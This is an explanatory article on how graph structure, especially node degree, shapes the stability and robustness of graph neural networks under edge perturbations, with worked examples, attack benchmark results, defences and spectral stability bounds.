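# How the structure of a graph affects the robustness of graph neural networks

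## Graphs, graph neural networks and how the effect of a changed edge is measured

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Edges can represent friendships between people, citations between papers or bonds between atoms. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs. It computes a vector for each node, called the node's embedding, by repeatedly combining the node's data with that of its neighbours. It then uses the embeddings to predict, for example, the subject of a paper or whether a molecule is mutagenic.

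The edges determine which data reach which node, so adding or removing an edge changes what the model computes even when no node's own data change. In practice the edges are often uncertain. *Robustness analysis of graph-based machine learning* (Kenlay, 2022) gives the examples of brain networks that researchers infer from noisy scans, social networks where bad actors send connection requests to manipulate a model, and online friendships that only approximate the real ones. One changed edge may alter the output a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the model, the node data and the structure of the graph around the edge.

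### Degree, Laplacian and spectrum

Suppose a graph has six nodes, numbered 1 to 6. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and a single edge joins node 3 to node 4. The degree of a node is the number of its edges, so nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2. The edge between nodes 3 and 4 is a bridge, an edge whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two.

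The adjacency matrix A records the same graph as a square table with one row and one column per node, holding a 1 where an edge exists and a 0 elsewhere. Let D be the diagonal matrix of node degrees. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. If every node u has a number x_u, and x is the vector of these numbers, multiplying x by L gives each node the sum of the differences between its own number and those of its neighbours. The quantity xᵀLx equals the sum of (x_u − x_v)² over all edges, so it measures how sharply the numbers vary across edges. The normalised Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix, rescales L by the node degrees, and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2.

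An eigenvector of L is an assignment of numbers to nodes that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. For the two-triangle graph, it is 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The eigenvector for 0 gives every node the same number, so it does not vary across any edge. A graph has as many zero eigenvalues as it has connected parts. The eigenvector for 0.44 is positive on one triangle and negative on the other. Its eigenvalue is small because it varies mostly across a single edge, the bridge. The second-smallest eigenvalue is the algebraic connectivity. It is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected, so deleting the bridge reduces it from 0.44 to 0.

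Researchers have also looked for links between the effect of changed edges and several simpler properties. *An Experimental Look at the Stability of Graph Neural Networks* (Colakoglu, 2024) examines density, diameter, edge connectivity, closeness centrality and assortativity. The table gives the first four and algebraic connectivity.

| Property | Definition | Value in the two-triangle graph |
|---|---|---|
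| Density | Edges present, as a share of all possible edges | 7 of 15, or 0.47 |
| Diameter | Greatest shortest-path distance between any two nodes | 3 (for instance from node 1 to node 5) |
| Edge connectivity | Fewest edges whose removal disconnects the graph | 1 |
| Algebraic connectivity | Second-smallest eigenvalue of L | 0.44 |
| Closeness centrality | For a node, 1 divided by its average distance to the others; for a graph, the mean over nodes | 0.71 for the joining nodes, 0.50 for the outer nodes, mean 0.57 |

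A graph has community structure when its nodes fall into groups, such as the two triangles, with many edges inside each group and few between groups. Homophily is the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class, where classes are the labels that a model has to predict. Heterophily is the tendency of edges to join nodes of different classes. If each triangle is one class, six of the seven edges join nodes of the same class. Assortativity corrects this share for chance. Random wiring with the same degrees would put about half of the edges within classes, so the assortativity is (6/7 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2), or 0.71. Communities and classes need not coincide. Mixing the class labels across the triangles would lower the homophily without changing the communities.

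### One layer of a graph neural network

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), on which much of the later work on changed edges builds. One layer turns the current vectors h of all nodes into new vectors z:

z_u = σ( Σ_v W h_v / √((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)) )

The sum runs over the neighbours v of node u, including u itself, which is why 1 is added to each degree d. W is a matrix of weights that the model learns in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the two-triangle graph, data passes between two outer nodes of the same triangle with weight 1/3, between an outer node and a joining node with weight 0.29, and between the two joining nodes with weight 1/4. A node with few neighbours has few terms in its sum, so adding or removing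 one edge changes a large part of it. Low-degree nodes therefore tend to be more vulnerable.

Deleting an edge from a GCN's input therefore removes one term from the sum at each endpoint. It also lowers the degree of both endpoints, which raises the weight of every other edge they have. Because of these higher weights, even one layer changes the vectors of the endpoints' neighbours. With L layers, the change can reach nodes L steps from an endpoint.

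Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, write a layer in matrix form as σ(g(S) X W), where X holds the node data and S is a matrix that represents the graph, such as A or L. The factor g(S) is the graph filter. Many filters are polynomials in S, and the k-th power of S carries data between nodes up to k steps apart. The learned weights W and the nonlinearity σ come after the filter and do not involve the edges. An edge perturbation adds or removes a set of edges while the nodes stay the same. It replaces S with a perturbed matrix S_p and enters each layer only through the difference g(S) − g(S_p), which is why so much of the theory studies filters on their own.

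A filter can also be understood through the spectrum. If S is the Laplacian L, the filter splits the node data into the eigenvector patterns of L and multiplies each pattern by a factor that depends on its eigenvalue. Kipf and Welling derived their formula this way. They took polynomials of the normalised Laplacian, kept only the constant and linear terms, and tied the two coefficients together, which left the matrix I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). Its eigenvalues go up to 2, so applying it repeatedly can make values grow very large. Giving each node an edge to itself before normalising reduces the largest eigenvalue to 1. Kenlay describes the result as a fixed low-pass filter, which preserves patterns that vary little across edges and damps those that vary sharply, followed by a learned update.

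Other models use different filters. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), for example, adds up the neighbours' data without dividing by degree and passes the sum through a small neural network. Deleting the bridge changes the outputs of only nodes 3 and 4 after one GIN layer, but of all six nodes after one GCN layer.

### Stability and robustness

Studies of changed edges measure two different outcomes. The first is how far the model's output moves. Colakoglu uses the relative change

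‖Φ(S,x) − Φ(S_p,x)‖ / ‖Φ(S,x)‖

where Φ is the trained model, x is the node data and the double bars stand for the length of a vector, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value of 0.1 means that the output has moved by a tenth of its original length. A model is stable if this number stays small.

Papers scale the distance differently. *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021) divides it by the size of the input, while *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* (Gany, Landrier and colleagues, 2026) uses the undivided distance. Numbers from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, though rankings within one paper are.

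The second outcome is robustness, the degree to which predictions stay correct. The usual measures are accuracy and its complement, the misclassification rate. Usage varies in the literature. Kenlay, for example, calls a model robust when its output changes little, which is stability in the sense used here.

Deleting an edge can change a GCN's outputs without changing its predictions, as the two-triangle graph shows. Nodes 1 to 3 belong to class A and have the input value 1, and nodes 4 to 6 belong to class B and have the input value −1. The model is one GCN layer with W = 1 and no nonlinearity, and it predicts class A wherever the output is above 0. Nodes 1 and 2 get 1/3 + 1/3 + 0.29 = 0.96. Node 3 gets 0.25 + 0.29 + 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.58, because the bridge connects it to a node of the other class. The other triangle gets the same values with a minus sign, so all six predictions are correct.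 Deleting the bridge gives every node of class A the output 1 and every node of class B the output −1. Node 3's output changes by 73 per cent and the relative change over the whole graph is 0.29, but all six predictions stay the same.

If the model instead has a badly placed cut-off and predicts class A only above 0.97, the predictions for nodes 1 and 2 switch from B to A even though the nodes move by less than 5 per cent, from 0.96 to 1. Node 3 also crosses the cut-off. Accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent, although the embeddings and the relative change are the same as before. Whether a prediction changes depends on the embedding's distance to the decision boundary, the line at which the predicted class changes, and on the direction in which the embedding moves. Relative change measures neither of these. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, describes a measure that takes the boundary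 into account, the classification margin, which is the predicted probability of a node's true class minus the highest probability of any other class. The margin is negative when the prediction is wrong.

Trained models show a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues changed edges in three ways and recorded both outcomes. One method picked pairs of nodes at random. Another, Wst-PGD, searched for the edges whose change would move the embeddings most under the worst possible node data. Their own method, Prob-PGD, searched for the edges whose change would move the embeddings most on average over the kind of data the nodes actually carry. In one dataset, MUTAG, which contains 188 molecules in two classes, they changed 5 per cent of the edges in the test graphs.

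With a simplified GIN on MUTAG, Prob-PGD moved the embeddings more than three times as far as random changes did (96 against 29). Yet accuracy fell further under random changes, from 83 to 71 per cent, than under Prob-PGD, where it fell to 77 per cent. With a GCN, random changes moved the embeddings but accuracy rose from 70 to 73 per cent. These differences are uncertain because the test set held fewer than 40 molecules and the GIN accuracies varied by up to 8 points between training runs. Across the nine combinations of dataset and model, Prob-PGD always moved the embeddings furthest, and it lowered accuracy the most in eight. Large movement is therefore a useful sign that accuracy may have fallen, but it does not reliably show by how much.

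The size of the change to the graph's matrix is an even weaker guide. Gany and colleagues deleted 10 per cent of the edges of Cora, a network of 2,708 papers and their citations. They then computed the operator norm of the difference between the old and new adjacency matrices, meaning the largest factor by which that difference can stretch a vector. The norm was 9.20 when they deleted edges in the dense core of the network and 4.23 when they deleted edges at random. It was 3.77, the smallest of all the strategies they tried, when they used an attack algorithm designed to spoil predictions.

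### Kinds of edge perturbation

Adding edges raises a graph's density and deleting them lowers it, but degree-preserving rewiring leaves it unchanged. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020) takes two edges, u–v and u′–v′, with no edges between the two pairs, and replaces them with u–u′ and v–v′, so every node keeps its degree. The paper gives communication networks as a real example, because each node may have a fixed capacity that is always fully used.

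Rewiring that preserves every node's degree can still change most other properties of a graph. In the two-triangle graph, replacing edges 1–2 and 5–6 with 1–5 and 2–6 leaves all six degrees unchanged. But three edges now join the two classes instead of one, and deleting a single edge can no longer disconnect the graph. Researchers can therefore use rewiring to test what degree alone explains.

The budget is the number of edges that a perturbation may change. Budgets stated as the same percentage can allow different numbers of changes, depending on the kind of perturbation. In a graph of 100 edges, Colakoglu counts ten deletions as a 10 per cent deletion and five rewiring operations as a 10 per cent rewiring. Each rewiring operation deletes two edges and adds two, so the rewiring alters twenty pairs of nodes, while the deletion alters only ten. Some studies also set a budget for each node,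 so that an attacker cannot concentrate all the changes around one node.

The choice of edges matters at least as much as their number. A random perturbation models noise, such as missing records or measurement error. A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging one within the budget, and according to Günnemann it can have dramatic effects where random changes often have minor ones. Worst cases matter even without an attacker, because in medicine or science an unlucky error can do the same harm. Finding the worst case is usually infeasible because the number of possible edge sets grows too quickly with the budget, so attack algorithms look for a good approximation. A successful attack proves that a model is not robust to that budget, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust, because a better search might have succeeded.

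Attacks can also be local or global. A local attack targets the prediction for one node and can use a different perturbation for each target, while a global attack has to lower accuracy over many nodes with a single perturbed graph. Misclassification rates from local attacks therefore tend to be much higher than accuracy losses from global ones, and the two are not directly comparable.

The last distinction is whether the graph is perturbed before or after training. In an evasion setting the perturbation comes after training, so the model's weights are fixed and only its input changes. The definition of stability above assumes this setting, since the same Φ appears in both terms of the subtraction. In a poisoning setting the model learns its weights from the already perturbed graph. Poisoning is harder to analyse because each candidate perturbation requires retraining the model, but Günnemann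 considers it the more natural setting when a single graph contains both the labelled nodes and the nodes to predict, as Cora does.

The same edge changes can affect accuracy very differently depending on whether they are made before or after training. Günnemann reports on a global poisoning attack that he and Zügner published in 2019, which changed 5 per cent of the edges and lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 percentage points. When they applied weights trained on the clean graph to the same perturbed graph, accuracy barely changed. The weights trained on the perturbed graph performed badly even on the original graph.

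## Attacks on nodes of low and high degree

In 2018 Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann published Nettack, one of the first attacks on graph neural networks, which targets one node at a time. Nettack trains a GCN as a surrogate for the model under attack, then searches for the changes that most reduce the target's classification margin in the surrogate. Researchers usually test it on 40 target nodes: ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margins, ten with the lowest margins and twenty random ones. Many later studies copied this choice or drew all their targets at random. Neither method selects targets by degree, and most nodes in the usual test graphs have few neighbours, so these samples rarely include well-connected nodes.

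Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, reran the main attacks with targets chosen partly by degree. They compared seven attacks: Nettack, five later search methods (FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack) and L¹D-RND, their own baseline, which is partly random and takes little compute. They attacked four ordinary models and nine with built-in defences (eight according to their abstract). The six graphs were four citation networks (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the larger ogb-arxiv) and two networks of linked Wikipedia pages (Squirrel and Chameleon). The study took 453,461 training runs, more than three-quarters of them to choose model settings.

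For all graphs except ogb-arxiv, the researchers made five random splits of the nodes, with 10 per cent for training, 10 per cent for choosing settings and 80 per cent for testing, and ran the experiment three times on each split. Each run had 50 targets in five groups of ten: the nodes with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the highest margin and the lowest margin, and a random group. The model classified every target correctly on the clean graph. The attacks changed between one and five edges per target, regardless of the target's degree. The researchers tested both evasion and poisoning attacks and recorded the misclassification rate among the targets.

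### Misclassification rates by degree

The table gives some of the rates by degree, averaged over the four undefended models and three of the strongest attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD) in the evasion setting.

| Degree of target | Misclassified on Cora | Misclassified on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% |
| 4 | 65% | 60% |
| 6 | 58% | 51% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
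| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The models misclassified nearly nine in ten degree-1 nodes, but few of degree 14 or 15. The error rate does not fall steadily between these extremes, and on Cora it rises from 29 per cent at degree 9 to 47 per cent at degree 12. Ngo and colleagues suggest that degree interacts with local structure and the bias of each model. The rise may also be chance, because the standard deviations at degrees 11 to 13 are above 40 percentage points. The table of rates does not include an attack budget, so it is better evidence of which nodes are more vulnerable than of the risk from a given number of edge changes.

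The same gap appears in the poisoning setting. Even without defences, models misclassified only 5 to 28 per cent of the highest-degree targets across Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, depending on the attack. The gap also appears when the attacker changes node data instead of edges, with attacks succeeding against 95 per cent of low-degree targets and 12 per cent of high-degree ones.

Leaving high-degree nodes out of a test therefore makes attacks look stronger. If an attack succeeds against 70 per cent of ordinary targets but only 10 per cent of highly connected ones, adding ten highly connected targets to a test of 40 ordinary ones lowers its success rate from 70 to 58 per cent. Ngo and colleagues measured the effect by running the attacks with and without degree as a criterion for choosing targets. Including degree lowered the misclassification rate by 9.8 percentage points on average, with drops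 of about 7 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15 on Pubmed. The largest drop, from 68 to 41 per cent, was for PGD with three edges against a GCN on Pubmed.

This matters more than another weakness of earlier studies, which often attacked models with fixed settings instead of settings chosen on validation data. Choosing the settings on validation data raised or lowered the rates by 5 points on average.

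The ranking of nodes by degree is well supported on these graphs, but the graphs are small and sparse. On ogb-arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. There is much less evidence about networks in which most nodes have dozens or hundreds of neighbours.

### How a large neighbourhood dilutes a new edge

Suppose a model represents each node by the unweighted average of its own feature vector and those of its neighbours. A node of degree 1 averages two vectors. After an attacker adds an edge, it averages three, so the new neighbour has a weight of 1/3. At a node of degree 20, the new neighbour has a weight of only 1/22.

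The number of edges that an attacker needs grows with degree as well. Let the target and its original neighbours all have the value 1, let every new neighbour have the value −1, and let the model predict the class from the sign of the average. For a target of original degree d with k new edges, the average is

(d + 1 − k) / (d + 1 + k)

This is negative only when k is greater than d + 1. The attacker needs 3 new edges to change the prediction at a node of degree 1, and 22 at a node of degree 20. The largest budget in the benchmark is five edges, which is enough only for nodes of degree 3 or lower.

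When a model sums the neighbours' data without dividing, as GIN does, each new neighbour moves the sum by the same amount whatever the target's degree. But the sum is d + 1 − k, which becomes negative at the same number of edges as the average does. In this example, a high degree protects the prediction in both models, but it limits how far the embedding moves only in the model that averages.

In real graphs, changing a single edge is often enough to change a node's predicted class. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a two-layer GCN and tried every possible change of one edge at every node, without retraining the model. Adding one edge could change the prediction for 80 per cent of nodes on Cora and 85 per cent on Citeseer. Deleting one could do so for only 14 per cent on each graph, and adding an edge could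 also flip every one of those nodes. One of the flipped nodes in Cora had 12 neighbours, and every node within two steps of it belonged to the same class as it did.

These rates are much higher than those in the benchmark, where the six search methods misled an undefended GCN on 23 to 35 per cent of targets in Cora and Citeseer with one edge in the evasion setting. Chen and colleagues searched exhaustively on the attacked model itself and included all nodes, while the benchmark's attacks relied on surrogate models and a fifth of its targets were the nodes of highest degree.

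Chen and colleagues explain the vulnerability with the breakdown point, a concept from robust statistics. It is the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can move a result arbitrarily far. If a node combines n vectors before the attack, including its own, a weighted mean has a breakdown point of 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible, because one infinitely large input makes the mean infinite. A median has a breakdown point of 1/2, because bad inputs can't control it until they are as numerous as the good ones. Chen and colleagues therefore propose replacing the weighted mean in a GCN with a median, or with a mean that discards the most extreme values.

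The breakdown point explains why one edge can be enough, but not why low-degree nodes are worse off. It is 1/3 for a node of degree 1 and 1/22 for a node of degree 20, the same fractions as the weights above. A lower breakdown point means less robustness, so by this measure the high-degree node is the more fragile of the two. This is because the measure allows arbitrarily large inputs, and an infinite value overwhelms the mean however small its weight. Real nodes have bounded data, as the paper acknowledges, so the weight of a new neighbour matters, and that weight falls as the target's degree rises.

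### The degree and distance of the new neighbour

The GCN formula divides by the neighbour's degree as well as the target's. If a target has one neighbour before the attack and gains another, its degree becomes 2. A new neighbour with degree 1 after the insertion has a weight of 1/√(3 × 2), or 0.41, while one with degree 99 has a weight of 1/√(3 × 100), or 0.06. The data of the well-connected neighbour therefore count for about a seventh as much.

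Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, derive for a one-layer GCN that low-degree targets are easier to attack and that low-degree neighbours do more harm. The result assumes that most of a node's original neighbours share its class and that every added edge brings in equally harmful data. When they drop the second assumption, of two possible neighbours with the same degree, the one less similar to the target does more harm. They estimate the harm from each possible edge by multiplying its GCN weight by a measure of the dissimilarity between the two nodes. By this estimate, a neighbour of degree 99 would have to be about seven times as dissimilar to the target as a neighbour of degree 1 to do the same harm.

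Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021), in *Structack*, extend the argument to several layers. They remove the nonlinear steps from a GCN and calculate how much a change in the original data of node w alters the final embedding of its neighbour u. With K layers, the answer is

1/√(d_u d_w) × Σ Π 1/d_v

The sum runs over all routes of K steps between the two nodes, and the product runs over the nodes v on each route. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the influence of w falls with the square root of its degree. They treat the sum over routes as fixed, but a node of higher degree may also have more routes to u, which would offset part of the fall.

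They tested the idea on five graphs: Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer, Pubmed and Polblogs, a network of political blogs. They sorted the nodes of each graph into ten equal groups by degree, added 5 per cent more edges between random members of two chosen groups, trained a GCN on the result and measured its overall accuracy. Edges between low-degree nodes lowered accuracy the most.

This supports the importance of degree but does not separate the two effects, because each end of an added edge is both a target and a new neighbour. The share of a node's neighbourhood that changes also depends on its degree. On Cora, the budget is about 250 edges and each group has about 250 nodes, so each node gains two edges on average when both ends lie in the same group. That triples the neighbourhood of a degree-1 node but enlarges that of a degree-20 node by only a tenth.

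In a second experiment, they varied the distance between the nodes they joined. They picked a random node, sorted all others into ten groups by shortest-path distance from it, and linked the chosen node to a random member of one group. Accuracy fell further when the linked nodes were farther apart. Their explanation is that nearby nodes tend to belong to the same community and share a class, so an edge between distant nodes is more likely to mix classes.

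Structack, the attack they based on these results, uses only the graph's edges. It selects the nodes with the lowest degree, or the lowest value of another centrality measure, and pairs them to make the two nodes in each pair as far apart or as dissimilar in position as possible. The attacker needs no class labels, node data or access to the model, yet Hussain and colleagues report that Structack does nearly as much damage as attacks that use them.

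When L¹D-RND adds an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes and connects the target to the one with the highest degree. The GCN weights suggest that this should be a bad choice, but in the benchmark L¹D-RND beat a fully random attack in 84 per cent of settings, and a version that only adds edges often did even better. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a highly connected node does more harm because it gathers data from many others and passes it on.

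The choice of model under attack may partly explain the conflict. Against an undefended GCN on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, L¹D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks, as expected from the GCN weights. GIN does not divide by degree, so it gives a highly connected neighbour the same weight as any other. The evidence that low-degree targets are more vulnerable is therefore stronger than the evidence that low-degree neighbours are more harmful.

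### Squirrel and Chameleon

Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilous graphs with 42 and 16 edges per node, while Cora has about two. If a high degree always protected nodes, Squirrel and Chameleon should be hard to attack. The table gives the misclassification rates of an undefended GCN in the poisoning setting.

| Attack | Cora, 1 edge | Cora, 5 edges | Squirrel, 1 edge | Squirrel, 5 edges | Chameleon, 1 edge | Chameleon, 5 edges |
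|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33% | 63% | 3% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| FGA | 30% | 65% | 64% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| PR-BCD | 33% | 64% | 70% | 74% | 65% | 75% |
| L¹D-RND | 15% | 35% | 35% | 71% | 36% | 68% |

By changing a single edge, PR-BCD misled the GCN on 70 per cent of targets in Squirrel, twice its rate on Cora. Changing four more raised the rate only slightly on Squirrel but nearly doubled it on Cora. The number of edges per node does not predict which graph is more robust.

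The results depend heavily on the choice of attack. Squirrel would appear almost immune if it were tested with Nettack alone. Nettack ranked first on the homophilous graphs and second to last on the heterophilous ones, while FGA ranked second on the homophilous graphs and first on the heterophilous ones. Averages over all seven attacks do not show these differences. For the undefended models, the average misclassification rate with one edge was 34 per cent on the heterophilous graphs and 28 per cent on the homophilous ones. With five edges, it was 47 per cent on the heterophilous graphs and 52 per cent on the homophilous ones.

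There are at least two possible reasons why one edge does so much damage in these dense graphs. GCNs usually perform poorly on heterophilous graphs, as Fang, Yang and colleagues note, so even their correct predictions may have small margins. The GCNs may also combine neighbours' data differently, because the settings Ngo and colleagues chose from for each model included taking the maximum instead of the sum or mean. With a maximum, one extreme neighbour can determine the result however many neighbours the node has. Their breakdowns by degree come from the citation graphs, so we don't know whether the best-connected pages in Squirrel and Chameleon are safer than the rest.

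Models with defences look more robust on heterophilous graphs than on homophilous ones. As the attack budget rose from one edge to five, their average misclassification rate rose from 16 to 23 per cent on heterophilous graphs and from 20 to 41 per cent on homophilous ones. Ngo and colleagues attribute this to the mixed neighbourhoods of heterophilous graphs, where one more dissimilar neighbour changes less. That would not explain why the first edge did more damage on heterophilous graphs when the models had no defence.

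Some of the low rates also have a trivial cause. GNNGuard, which reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes, was the most effective defence on the homophilous graphs, with misclassification rates of 5 to 6 per cent for a budget of one edge. On Chameleon it removed every edge, so its misclassification rate was zero for all attacks and budgets. A model that ignores the edges is unaffected by changes to them, but it also gains nothing from the graph. The misclassification rate does not measure this drawback, because it counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack.

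### Other explanations for the degree gap

Low-degree nodes are harder to classify even without an attack. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a GCN is less accurate on these nodes in the clean versions of Cora and Citeseer, because they have fewer neighbours to provide useful information. Researchers who measure accuracy only after an attack could mistake this existing weakness for a lack of robustness.

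The benchmark rules out the simplest form of this error, since all its targets start out correctly classified. A subtler form is still possible, because correct predictions may have smaller margins for low-degree nodes than for high-degree nodes, in which case a smaller change would flip them. The benchmark has separate groups of targets for degree and for margin, but researchers would need to compare low-degree and high-degree nodes with the same margin to separate the two effects.

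Giving every node the same budget also complicates the comparison, because one new edge doubles the neighbourhood of a degree-1 node but enlarges that of a degree-20 node by 5 per cent. In the averaging example above, the result depends only on the ratio of k to d + 1, so the gap between low-degree and high-degree nodes there would disappear if the attacker could add edges in proportion to d + 1. Any gap that remained in real graphs under such a budget would have to come from something other than dilution, such as smaller margins or a different mix of classes among the neighbours. The benchmark does not test this, because its budgets are the same at every degree, and neither does the single-edge search by Chen and colleagues. The experiments by Hussain and colleagues measure overall accuracy and fix the total number of edges, so they do not separate these effects.

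The appropriate budget depends on the threat. If each fake edge takes an attacker the same effort, a fixed number is realistic, and high-degree nodes are harder to attack. Random errors are more likely to affect a similar share of edges at every node. If each edge has a 10 per cent chance of being missing from the data, a degree-20 node loses two of its neighbours on average, while a degree-1 node has a one in ten chance of losing its only neighbour. Low-degree nodes are still at greater risk of a drastic change, but most of them are unaffected.

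When an attack adds many edges to a low-degree node, the node's original class may also no longer be correct. For example, after five edges are added to a degree-1 node, five of its six neighbours are new.

Fang, Liu and colleagues found that two defended models were still less accurate on low-degree nodes than on high-degree ones under attack. They perturbed Cora and Citeseer with Metattack, the global poisoning attack that Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, at a rate of 25 per cent of the edges. One model, Jaccard, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features before training. The other, SVD, replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its main patterns. The undefended GCN already had the same bias on the clean graphs, so the results do not show how much of the gap the attack caused.

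To reduce the gap, they built a model called De2GNN. It removes edges between dissimilar nodes throughout the graph and adds edges from low-degree nodes to others that seem to belong to the same class. It also builds a second graph from the node data alone, which an attack on the edges cannot affect, and learns how much each node should rely on each graph. They report that this improves accuracy on low-degree nodes in perturbed graphs. This is consistent with dilution, since every correct neighbour the model adds reduces the weight of a false one, but the second graph would help these nodes even if dilution played no part.

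## A bound on the change in terms of node degree

In *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, Kenlay, Thanou and Dong express the link between degree and vulnerability mathematically. They derive an upper limit on how much a graph filter's output can change when edges change. The limit depends on how many edges change at each node and on the degrees of the nodes involved, and it holds for any node data in an evasion setting. Most earlier limits of this kind depended only on the overall size of the change to the graph's matrix, so they don't show which edges matter.

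### From the changed matrix to its largest row

The derivation uses the normalised Laplacian L, whose diagonal entries are always 1 and whose entry for an edge between u and v is −1/√(d_u d_v). If L_p is the same matrix for the perturbed graph, the change is E = L_p − L. The derivation bounds the operator norm ‖E‖₂, the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector.

The row of E that belongs to node u, written E_u, is easier to interpret than the whole matrix, because it depends only on edges at u and on the degrees at their ends. Let ‖E_u‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values in that row. Then

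‖E‖₂ ≤ max_u ‖E_u‖₁

This holds because E is symmetric, so it has an eigenvector x whose eigenvalue μ satisfies |μ| = ‖E‖₂. If u is the node where |x_u| is largest, then |μ||x_u| = |Σ_v E_uv x_v| ≤ |x_u| Σ_v |E_uv|. Dividing by |x_u| shows that |μ| is at most the sum of the absolute values in row u.

The row sum has an exact formula with three parts:

‖E_u‖₁ = Σ_deleted 1/√(d_u d_v) + Σ_added 1/√(d′_u d′_v) + Σ_remaining |1/√(d_u d_v) − 1/√(d′_u d′_v)|

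The sums run over the neighbours v that u loses, gains and keeps. A prime marks a degree after the perturbation. The edges that u keeps contribute because their entries change whenever the degree of either endpoint changes.

### Bounding each row

To bound the row sum, the paper replaces the individual neighbours' degrees with a few summary numbers. The table defines them and gives their values at node 3 of the two-triangle graph when the bridge between nodes 3 and 4 disappears.

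| Symbol | Meaning | Value at node 3 |
|---|---|---|
| d_u, d′_u | Degree of u before and after | 3, 2 |
| Δ⁻_u | Number of edges deleted at u | 1 |
| Δ⁺_u | Number of edges added at u | 0 |
| δ_u, δ′_u | Lowest degree among u's neighbours before and after | 2, 2 |
| α_u | Largest relative change in degree at u or any of its original neighbours | 1/3 |

The bound is

‖E_u‖₁ ≤ Δ⁻_u/√(d_u δ_u) + Δ⁺_u/√(d′_u δ′_u) + [α_u/(1 − α_u)] × (d_u − Δ⁻_u)/√(d_u δ_u)

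The parts for deleted and added edges replace each neighbour's degree with the lowest degree in the neighbourhood, which can only increase the sum. The part for remaining edges uses the largest possible change in their weights, which occurs when both ends lose a share α_u of their edges and the weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α_u). The largest total over all nodes is an upper bound on ‖E‖₂.

When degrees change little, α_u is close to zero and the row bound is approximately

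Δ⁺_u/√(d′_u δ′_u) + Δ⁻_u/√(d_u δ_u)

Both fractions shrink as degrees rise, and both grow with the number of changes at u. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong conclude that filters are most stable when the changed edges join high-degree nodes and the changes are spread over the graph rather than concentrated around one node.

The full bound requires α_u to be below 1 for every node, so no node's degree may double. This rules out adding even one edge to a degree-1 node. The bound also requires that no node be isolated before or after the perturbation, which rules out deleting a degree-1 node's only edge. It therefore gives no guarantee for the nodes most affected in the attack tests.

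### From the matrix to the filter's output

A filter g is linearly stable if ‖g(L) − g(L_p)‖₂ ≤ C‖E‖₂ for some constant C independent of the graph. The left side is the farthest the output can move for an input of length 1. For the low-pass filter g(λ) = 1/(1 + aλ) with a > 0, C = a. For a polynomial filter Σ θ_k λ^k, C = Σ k|θ_k| if the eigenvalues of the graph's matrix lie between −1 and 1, so high powers raise the constant. Multiplying C by the degree bound on ‖E‖₂ limits how far the output can move relative to the length of the input.

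We can calculate a value for every step in the example of deleting the bridge from the two-triangle graph. Suppose the input is 1 at each node of one triangle and −1 at each node of the other, and the filter is 1/(1 + λ), for which C = 1.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Output movement for this input, relative to the input's length | 0.19 |
| Largest relative movement for any input | 0.20 |
| C‖E‖₂ | 0.38 |
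| C times the largest row sum | 0.52 |
| C times the degree bound | 0.82 |

The final bound is more than four times the actual change in the output. It is also useless in this case, because the filter's range already gives a limit at least as tight. The filter multiplies the input's component along each eigenvector by a factor between 1/3 and 1, so no change of edges can move the output by more than 2/3 of the input's length.

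The shorter formula for small changes in degree gives 0.41, which is below the true row sum of 0.52. The formula helps show what matters, but it is not a guaranteed bound when degrees change by a third.

### One rewiring in a regular graph

Degree-preserving rewiring removes the most complicated part of the bound. Since no degree changes, α_u is zero and the remaining edges keep their weights. If r_u rewiring operations involve node u, it loses r_u edges and gains r_u, so the bound becomes

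‖E‖₂ ≤ max_u 2r_u/√(d_u δ_u)

Suppose every node has degree d and one rewiring takes place. Each of the four nodes involved loses one edge and gains another, each with weight 1/d, so the row sum is 2/d. That is 0.5 for d = 4 and 0.05 for d = 40. The rewiring can therefore change the output of a filter with C = 1 by at most half of the input's length when d = 4, and by at most a twentieth when d = 40. The largest eigenvalue of E is also 2/d, so replacing ‖E‖₂ with the row sum does not loosen the bound here.

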